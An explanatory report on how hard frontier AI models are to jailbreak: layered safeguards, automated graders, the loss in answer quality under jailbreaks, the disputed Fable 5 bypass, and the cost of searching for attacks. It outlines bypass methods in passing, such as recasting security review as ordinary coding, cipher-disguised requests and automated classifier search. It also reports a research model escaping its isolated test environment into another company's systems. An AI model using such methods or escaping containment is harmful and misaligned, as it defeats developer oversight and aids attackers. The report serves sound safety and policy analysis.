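# How hard it is to jailbreak frontier AI models, and whether safeguards hold under sustained attack

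## Jailbreaks, safeguards and what it means for a safeguard to hold

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code in response to requests. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. The knowledge that makes these models useful to a biologist or a network engineer can also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore use safeguards, which are any measures intended to stop a model from giving harmful help, from training methods to account closures. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent.

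The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, its testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they attacked. Some of those systems gave way to widely known tricks, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. That difference matters a good deal to someone who wants to cause harm but has limited patience. Whether a safeguard holds depends on who is attacking, what resources they have, and what the developer does once an attack succeeds.

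### What counts as a jailbreak and what does not

Getting dangerous help by simply asking for it is not a jailbreak. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models answered some malicious requests directly, with no attack. Those are failures of coverage, because the developer either never taught the model to refuse that request or set the boundary for refusals elsewhere. A wrong dose in a medical answer is not a jailbreak either, since nobody was trying to get past a safeguard.

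Prompt injection is more closely related to jailbreaking, but the user is the victim instead of the attacker. The attacker puts hostile instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user, such as a web page or an email. The defences differ because a model can learn to ignore instructions in a web page but would be useless if it ignored its user. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests for the two separately. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for that model, covers prompt injection under its own heading and divides jailbreak tests into static attacks, whose wording stays the same however the model responds, and multi-turn attacks, which unfold over several messages.

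A third route is to alter the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute describes this as cheap and technically basic for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some developers also let customers retrain a model that stays on the developer's computers, which the Institute considers a possible source of further weaknesses. Jailbreaks matter most for hosted models, which users reach only through a website or programming interface, because attackers have little besides words to work with.

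### The layers between a request and a harmful answer

If a user asks a hosted chatbot for help making a pathogen more dangerous, the first obstacle is refusal training, in which the developer shows the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining. The tendency to refuse ends up in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. The model has no list of forbidden topics to check requests against, which is one reason an oddly framed request can slip past. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still need to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

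This safeguard is usually a classifier that flags harmful exchanges. It can be a separate model or a detector that reads the main model's internal signals. One classifier can read the request before the main model answers, and another can read the answer before the user sees it. OpenAI's image generator, for example, has a monitor that checks all the text and images going into the tool, stops the job if any of it breaks policy, and then checks the finished picture. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do comparable work in real time for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read internal signals, called activation classifiers. When monitoring its own research, OpenAI runs them on every fragment of text a model produces and passes anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators.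 The full monitoring system uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

The developer of a classifier must choose how suspicious an exchange has to look before the system blocks it. A strict setting stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests from users, which is called overblocking. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that this trade-off is easier in fields with few innocent uses.

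Two imperfect layers can let through far fewer harmful requests than one. If a model answers 8 harmful requests in 100, a classifier misses 5 in 100, and their errors are independent, only 4 requests in 1,000 get through. But attackers look for wording that defeats both, so real errors will not be independent. For example, the Institute notes that a capable model may be able to process a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

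One layer can also hide the failure of another. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, including versions unavailable to ordinary users. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused them all. An ordinary user would not have seen that one of the system's two barriers, the model's own refusals, was nearly absent on this task. SecureBio reported the gap, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

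Refusals and real-time classifiers mostly assess the current exchange. Batch-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges or accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains why this is needed: a message may seem harmless alone but worrying as part of a long conversation, or of several. Automated tools flag exchanges, and trained staff then read them with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour, because the tools can miss intent and nuance. This review is slower than blocking, so the user may already have the answer by the time a person looks.

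Reviewers can still take away the account. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately for a serious violation, and may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Its rules also cover attempts to circumvent safeguards, so an attacker can be penalised even if the jailbreak fails. OpenAI can also respond more mildly, because it has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can adjust the model's behaviour for users it considers potentially high-risk.

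A developer may learn of a jailbreak from its monitors, from an outsider who claims a bounty, or from red teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system in order to find its weaknesses. It can then retrain the model or the classifiers against that method. If the developer hosts the only copy of the model, every user gets the repaired version. After automated red teaming found universal jailbreaks (single methods that work across most harmful requests in a domain) in GPT-5.6, OpenAI extended its classifiers to cover more of them. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

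### What an outside attacker can see

Attackers see the messages they send, the answers they get, and any refusal, block or ban. They do not see the model's weights, the internal signals that an activation classifier reads, the threshold at which it blocks, or whether a reviewer has looked at their activity. They may not know which layer stopped a failed request, and they cannot be sure that a successful one went unnoticed.

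OpenAI also withholds the full reasoning its models produce on the way to an answer. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who extracted some of this reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking encryption or reaching a database. They probably wanted it to help train another model. The earliest activity OpenAI observed dates from the first week of July 2026, and it announced the disruption on 30 September, though it may have cut the operators off well before then. The case shows that patient questioning can expose parts of a system that its developer meant to hide.

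Official testers often see more than an attacker with an ordinary account does. SecureBio, for example, could compare versions of a model with and without classifiers, which lets a tester locate a weakness with much less guessing. Results obtained with this access don't directly show what an ordinary attacker could do.

### OpenAI's deployment safeguards in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company fits these layers together. Its background is an incident in July, when an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No jailbreaker was involved, and much of the document concerns models that misbehave unprompted, but the part on public release also covers attackers.

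A Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four overlapping protections. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, limits the files, tools and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors for abnormal behaviour so that staff can intervene. If one protection fails, another should prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an alert. The mix changes as a model moves from research to use by employees and then to the public. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Isolation is less effective once anyone can sign up, including people trying to make the model do harm, so for public models OpenAI relies mainly on the model's training, classifiers and investigation after the event.

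Before each move, a safety review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI also runs an automated system that attacks its most advanced models before release, and outside parties test the protections against misuse, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company has delayed some releases, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because the models did not yet meet its standards. After release, AI agents and human reviewers search for users who are pursuing cyberattacks or biological weapons, or copying the model, and can combine evidence from several accounts. Two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, reserve stronger capabilities for people OpenAI has vetted. When a safeguard breaks, 日本時事新聞 reports, the company investigates, whether or not harm followed, and discloses the incident where it judges that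 possible and appropriate.

This is good evidence that the layers exist and that OpenAI expects some of them to fail some of the time. Only attacks can show how much effort it takes to get through them all, and that effort will depend on the attacker.

### Who the safeguards are up against

Four kinds of attacker cover most of the discussion. The boundaries between them are rough, and so are the amounts.

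| Attacker | Skill at jailbreaking | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | Little; tries tricks found online | Minutes to an evening | A subscription |
| Unskilled person with harmful aims | Little, and often little knowledge of the harmful field either | Days or weeks | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars |
| Skilled group | High; revises its attacks as the target responds | Months | Tens of thousands of dollars or more |
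| State | Specialist teams, possibly with inside information | Years | No practical limit |

The attackers in the table differ more in skill than in money. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own experts to develop a comparable attack on a well-defended system. But a curious user who means no harm may post a working jailbreak online, giving an unskilled person with harmful aims an attack they could not have developed themselves.

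States are a special case because, besides jailbreaking a model, they can try to steal its weights or train their own. Over time, training a model also becomes possible for others, since the cost of building one with any given ability has historically fallen fast. Safeguards on a hosted model are therefore most useful against the people in the two middle rows, who intend harm but have limited means.

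### Three senses of "hold"

People who say a safeguard holds may mean different things. A safeguard *holds outright* if nobody ever breaks it. It *holds by difficulty* if breaking it takes more time, effort or money than the relevant attackers will spend. It *holds by repair* if the developer notices breaks and fixes them before they cause serious harm.

The last two can be written as comparisons. A safeguard holds by cost if the cost of finding a working jailbreak (*C*) is greater than the most an attacker will spend (*B*), for every attacker the developer has in mind. It holds by repair if the time from a jailbreak's first use to its closure (*D*) is shorter than the time an attacker needs it to keep working to do serious harm (*H*).

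None of the systems the UK AI Security Institute tested had safeguards that withstood every attack, and the Institute does not treat that as the goal. It argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can delay harmful uses from becoming easy and common. OpenAI's layered safeguards, which include alerts and investigations, likewise make most sense as an attempt to make jailbreaks harder and to fix the weaknesses that successful ones expose.

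An invented chatbot, Alder, shows how a safeguard can hold in one sense but not another. A skilled attacker needs 60 hours to find a universal jailbreak for Alder's biological safeguards, and the company closes each one two days after its first use. The safeguards don't hold outright, because people do break them. They do hold in the sense that breaking them takes too long for an unskilled person who will spend only 20 hours. They don't hold in that sense against a skilled group with 500 hours, which is enough time to find several jailbreaks.

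But suppose the group's project needs Alder's help for three weeks. Each jailbreak lasts two days, so the group must find eleven in a row. If each takes as long to find as the first, the group needs 660 hours, which is more than it has. Alder's safeguards then hold because repairing each jailbreak makes the whole project take too long. This conclusion is fragile, because practice might make the later jailbreaks faster to find, or the group might ask all its questions in the first two days.

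If the group needs only one answer, it can copy that down within the hour. A repair two days later is then too late, so Alder also fails when judged by repair time. And if someone posts the jailbreak publicly, the next person needs only a few minutes to break Alder instead of 60 hours. Until the company closes the jailbreak, the time required no longer protects Alder from anyone who has seen the post.

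## What counts as a successful jailbreak

An invented chatbot, Alder, might take 60 hours to jailbreak or only six, depending partly on what counts as a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker gets it to answer seven of ten questions about growing a dangerous pathogen. Each answer is a page long, but two contain mistakes that would ruin an experiment, and a university textbook covers most of the rest. One tester might record seven successes, since Alder should have refused all ten questions. Another might record a failure, because no single method worked on the whole list. A biologist might doubt that the attacker had gained anything.

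### Four measures of success

These people disagree because they care about different things. The table sets out four of them.

| Dimension | What a tester asks | How a jailbreak can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | On how many harmful requests does the same method work? | It works on one request and fails on similar ones |
| Detail | Does the answer give steps, quantities or working code? | The model agrees to help, then writes generalities |
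| Accuracy and usefulness | Is the answer right, and could someone act on it? | The steps look convincing but fail in practice |
| Added capability | What does the answer give an attacker that other tools don't? | A free model gives the same answer with no jailbreak |

Breadth and detail are the easiest to measure, because a tester can judge both from transcripts. Judging accuracy takes an expert and sometimes a laboratory. Measuring added capability, which researchers often call uplift, means comparing the model with everything else the attacker might use, and the result can change whenever someone releases a better free model. An attack success rate (the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that get a harmful answer) therefore usually reflects breadth and detail much more than accuracy or added capability.

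### How broad is universal?

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, compared leading models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The comparison used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosive; and cyber. Half the requests are technical and would be dangerous to answer whatever the reason for asking. The other half state a harmful aim openly. A method counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain.

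Some bounty programmes, in which developers pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, set a stricter bar by requiring one method to get answers to every question on a fixed list. A method that works on nine requests in ten should pass FAR.AI's bar comfortably. But if its success on each question is independent of the others, it would get answers to all the questions on a ten-question list only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Under the same assumption, a method that works 75% of the time would get all ten in about 6% of tries. If the list had 72 questions, even a method that works 99% of the time would fail more often than not.

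Real questions aren't independent, since a developer protects some topics more heavily than others. One or two well-guarded questions may decide whether anyone wins the bounty, but they would barely affect a score out of 72. Which standard is more informative depends on what the attacker lacks. Someone who needs help with every stage of a project needs a jailbreak that works on nearly all the questions, but someone stuck on a single step needs only one good answer, and a jailbreak that supplied just that answer wouldn't count as a success under either standard.

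Two testers can reach very different conclusions about the same model. 0DIN, a company with its own jailbreak scanner, tested three Claude models against a catalogue of known attacks. In *One jailbreak made headlines*, it reported 130 working jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and 11 in Fable 5, and expected the last number to rise with more testing. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. The two groups used different attacks, so their different standards for a successful jailbreak may not explain the whole gap.

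### Automated graders and their mistakes

The first stage of FAR.AI's design calls for 240,000 answers (1,500 attacks for each of 40 requests on four models), which is too many for people to read. Timm and colleagues therefore gave the grading to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance with the harmful request, relevance to the attacker's goal, and match with a rubric, a checklist of harmful details that a full answer might contain. An answer counts as a successful jailbreak if it scores at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 against the rubric. The rubric threshold is lower because an answer can be dangerous without containing every item on the list.

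The researchers wrote the rubrics by collecting ten answers to each request from a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and extracting the important details. A grader can use these rubrics to check whether an answer is thorough, but not whether it is correct. If DeepSeek got a quantity wrong, the rubric may contain the same mistake. A correct answer that uses a different method could also get a low score.

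Five FAR.AI red teamers checked the automated graders by labelling 600 answers. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample and generally agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The team then did a blind review of every answer on which the human and automated labels differed. The graders matched the final human labels 89.0% of the time. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

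Missed jailbreaks lower the reported success rate, while false positives raise it. If *r* is the true share of answers that are jailbreaks, the graders will on average report a share of 0.764*r* + 0.023(1 − *r*).

| True success rate | Rate the graders would report |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 100% | 76% |

The graders overstate the success rate when the true rate is below about 9% and understate it above that. For a model that gives a harmful answer only 1% of the time, about three quarters of the flagged answers would be false alarms. Testers can correct this with fairly little work, because there are few flagged answers to read. Missed jailbreaks are harder to find, because testers would have to search all the answers that the graders passed as harmless.

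The jailbreaks that graders missed also make FAR.AI's bar for a universal jailbreak much stricter than it looks. If the average error rates applied to every method, a method would have to work on about 98% of requests to score the 75% needed to pass. In biology, where the graders missed 33% of jailbreaks, a method that always worked would average about 67% and pass only by luck. In cyber, where they missed 11.4%, a true rate of about 85% would be enough. But ten methods passed the biology bar against Grok 4.3, a SpaceXAI model, which suggests that the graders recognise some methods' answers much better than others.

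FAR.AI's counts for weakly defended models are therefore probably too low. A random search through 1,000 attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's estimates of what a jailbreak costs depend on the same grades. The count of zero for Fable 5 is harder to interpret, because the 600 answers used to check the graders came from earlier Claude and GPT models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The check therefore didn't measure the graders' errors on Fable 5. A method that worked on 80% of requests could also have scored below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors are similar enough across models that the ranking still holds. That seems right, because an experienced red teamer's 500 attacks included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Fable 5, and grading errors of this size could hardly produce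 such a gap.

### Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

FAR.AI did not test whether the answers were accurate. Earlier research had found that an attacker could get past a model's refusals and still get a bad answer. In 2025 Kristina Nikolić and colleagues measured the "jailbreak tax", their term for the loss in answer quality caused by the jailbreak itself. They tried eight attacks on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, and was largest for attacks in which another language model rewrote the request.

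*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) repeated the exercise with stronger models and more realistic attacks. The researchers collected 28 jailbreaks from bounty submissions, expert red teamers and published papers, 19 of which disguise the text with some kind of cipher. They applied each jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, mostly in biology, and compared the scores with the same model's scores on the plain questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

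On average, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance, a drop of 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. Weaker models often failed because they could not decode the ciphers. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort outscored an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark, so an attacker would do better to jailbreak the stronger model, despite the performance loss, than to use the weaker one without a jailbreak.

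Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark with the most demanding reasoning and 12.0% on one that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, where the model has to act over many steps, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by 40% on average. This loss may therefore still hinder someone who wants a model to carry out a long project, though one preliminary experiment is weak evidence.

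The average loss of ability over 28 jailbreaks can also mislead, because most of them don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues checked this with 25 harmful biology prompts. Some elaborate ciphers got past the classifiers more than half the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that a classifier will let through, succeeded on 92–100% of the prompts and reduced the ability of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. The researchers recommend that developers stop counting on a loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe to release.

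The study covers only Claude models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Timm and colleagues cite it as evidence that the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve, which is one reason they don't treat unmeasured accuracy as a serious gap. This somewhat overstates the results, because the tax has become small for recalling facts but remains noticeable for difficult reasoning and may be large for agentic work.

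### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after thousands of hours of red teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request in a sensitive field such as cybersecurity, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead.

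Within about two days, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several AI agents to get answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted screenshots. Anthropic denied that these showed a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

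Anthropic's denial depends on a demanding definition, in which a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and that the separate classifiers kept working. But refusal training is a safeguard too, so talking a model out of its refusals is a jailbreak in the usual sense. Pliny seems to have beaten that layer but gained little that was not already public, although the evidence for how little was gained is Anthropic's own reading of the examples.

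A less dramatic finding by Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had much greater consequences. Its researchers tested Fable 5 on code with known security flaws and on new code where they had planted flaws. Anthropic shared their report with Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security. In her account, quoted in Willison (2026), the model refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the job as ordinary coding work. The researchers then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

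Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the bypass with White House officials on 11 June and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) mentions calls from at least five other companies. Officials concluded that the bypass gave users access to dangerous cyber capabilities. They also regarded Mythos as more capable than any other model on the market, which would make a gap in Fable 5's safeguards more serious than the same gap in another model's.

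By the government's account, export controls were a last resort. White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the bypass or pausing access.

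The government was also worried about Chinese access. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) reports that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the June decision. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the decision. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a summary of WIRED's reporting, says the National Security Agency had found ways to disable some of the safeguards. If so, officials may have known of weaknesses beyond those in Amazon's report.

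Anthropic gives a different account. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived early in the evening of 12 June and barred access for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the bypass as narrow and the flaws it revealed as few, minor and already known. The company argued that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

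Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested how much the bypass added to what people could already do with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Moussouris thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report, because defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision.

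Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the method could expose. A bypass that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, where Fable 5's underlying model outperforms its competitors. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report. Outsiders can't weigh the government's evidence either, because the letter to Anthropic gave no specifics. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

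### The repair and its side effects

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that the few remaining answers may lack the detail an attacker would need. The company also says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

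The 99% figure applies to one technique, and a classifier trained on that technique may do worse against a variation. The repair also made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. These false positives are hard to avoid when the bypass works by describing security work as ordinary programming.

Anthropic chose to have its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless but look like harmful ones. The company calls this range of requests a safety margin, and Fable 5 launched with a larger one than any earlier Claude model. Anyone who gets an answer to a harmless request in that range has technically jailbroken the model. A larger margin creates more opportunities for such jailbreaks, so a simple count of bypasses could rise when a developer becomes more cautious.

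Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic agreed to work with government officials on protocols for its current and future models and to tell them about malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### A proposed scale for severity

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It starts from three rough categories. A minor jailbreak gets an answer only from within the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

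The draft scale, which Anthropic published once Fable 5 was back, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The letters stand for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or offensive tasks the same technique works on.
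- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if there is no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Answers with many errors reduce the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. The scale therefore accounts for accuracy, which FAR.AI's grading leaves out.

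Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model would behave the same way, because every security scanner now detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

The scale clarifies what the two sides disputed about Amazon's bypass, but not who was right. If weaker models could do everything the bypass allowed, the capability gain is zero and the result is CJS-0. If the bypass also unlocked abilities that only Mythos had, it could score much higher, because it seems to have needed little skill at manipulating models. Someone would have to test it on hard problems to find out. The draft also doesn't specify what happens when a developer and a government score the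 same jailbreak differently.

Another drawback of comparing a jailbreak with other available tools is that one company's score depends on how well its competitors protect their models. If an attacker can easily get the same help from a poorly defended model elsewhere, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little and scores low. The low score fairly describes what the attacker gains today, but it would be a poor reason for Anthropic to leave the jailbreak open, since the competitor might fix its own model next month.

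### The unpublished jailbreak of July 2026

A July 2026 claim of a universal jailbreak is harder to assess than Pliny's screenshots or Amazon's report because nobody published the method. The claim could well be true, and Anthropic had said in June that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But "universal" might mean that it worked on every question on a short list or on three quarters of a long one. Without the full answers, outsiders can't tell whether they were detailed and correct, whether weaker models would have given them freely, or whether they came from Fable 5 rather than Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when a classifier intervenes.

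Someone who finds a universal jailbreak has a good reason to keep it private, since publishing it would let others use it. They can still have it tested by showing the method to the developer or a government tester, who can then confirm that it works without revealing how. FAR.AI did something similar when it sent full transcripts to the companies whose models it had jailbroken and published a redacted report.

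FAR.AI's own test of Fable 5, in the week of 13 July, found no universal jailbreak, but it used only static attacks, so it can't settle whether one exists. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, though they noted that these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. A skilled person working by hand could have found a jailbreak that their search would miss.

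The July method does not appear to have become public since, and no outside tester appears to have confirmed it. A different complaint surfaced on 5 December. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher and colleagues from the security group SEI CERT described several ways around the protections of Anthropic's chatbots in July. The researcher says that these methods still work and that the company doesn't answer his emails. Nothing connects his complaint to the unpublished jailbreak. Five months without a repair would be a serious failure if his methods unlock dangerous help, but Anthropic may have had more urgent things to fix if they only reach into the safety margin.

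## How the cost of a jailbreak is measured

Once testers agree on what counts as a jailbreak, they can measure how much effort it takes to find one, but most published results give only an attack success rate. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two models that are each asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it on the first attempt, while the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives an attack success rate of 100% for both models, although the second took ten times as many attempts.

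An average over many methods can hide even more, because it doesn't show whether any single method is reliable. Suppose an attacker tries 100 methods and they succeed on 1% of requests overall. Each method could work on about one request in a hundred, which would leave the attacker with nothing reliable. It could also be that one method always works and the other 99 never do, in which case the attacker has a universal jailbreak after trying at most 100 methods.

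A success rate is more informative if it refers to a fixed number of attempts. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, a company that also holds public red-teaming competitions, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance for requests about chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 18 attempts to jailbreak Neon and 71 to jailbreak Astra. Judging the difficulty would also require knowing how much an attempt costs, whether failures lead to a ban, and whether the first success is a reusable method or a lucky answer.

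### Four units of effort

Researchers have used four units to measure effort, and each one leaves out costs that could matter to a real attacker.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | A skilled red teamer's working hours | Years of practice, and notes and scripts from earlier projects |
| Queries | Messages sent to the target | Preparation done elsewhere, and the price of each message |
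| Money | Usually the developer's charges for using the model | Failed research, tools already built, lost accounts |
| Computation | Arithmetic done by every model involved | Human ingenuity and the risk of detection |

How hard a jailbreak looks depends on the unit of measurement. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries. Many people could afford $330, but an attacker sending one query a second would need more than a week, and each query would give Anthropic a chance to notice. The $330 is also unlikely to include the work of developing the attack or the cost of replacing accounts that Anthropic closes along the way.

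Expert time is a better measure of ingenuity. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's testing, Davies contrasts five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. These times are counted from when the expert starts work on the target, so they exclude the time spent learning what the expert already knows. They may also exclude failed research. A team that spends a month on an approach that fails and then succeeds with another in an afternoon could report either figure, depending on when it thinks the project began.

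All four units measure the effort of finding a jailbreak and leave out the effort of using one that somebody else has found. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system that separately grades how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, much as Anthropic's draft scale does.

### FAR.AI's formula

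Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated the dollar cost of searching for a jailbreak. They started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, taken mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and based their estimate on the results, assuming an attacker with the same building blocks.

This imaginary attacker takes candidates from the pool one at a time, in random order, and tries each on eight harmful requests from one domain. If a candidate works on fewer than four, the attacker throws it away. Otherwise the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops the search at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

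*Cost* = *c* × [*k* + *s*(*K* − *k*)] × (*N* / *W*) × *R*

The last column below gives values for an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Average price of one attempt | $0.05 |
| *k* | Requests in the quick test | 8 |
| *K* | Requests in the full test | 103 |
| *s* | Average probability that a candidate passes the quick test | 4% |
| *N* | Candidates in the pool | 1,000 |
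| *W* | Total success weight: every candidate's probability of passing both tests, added up | 20 |
| *R* | Correction for near-duplicates (1 or more) | 2 |

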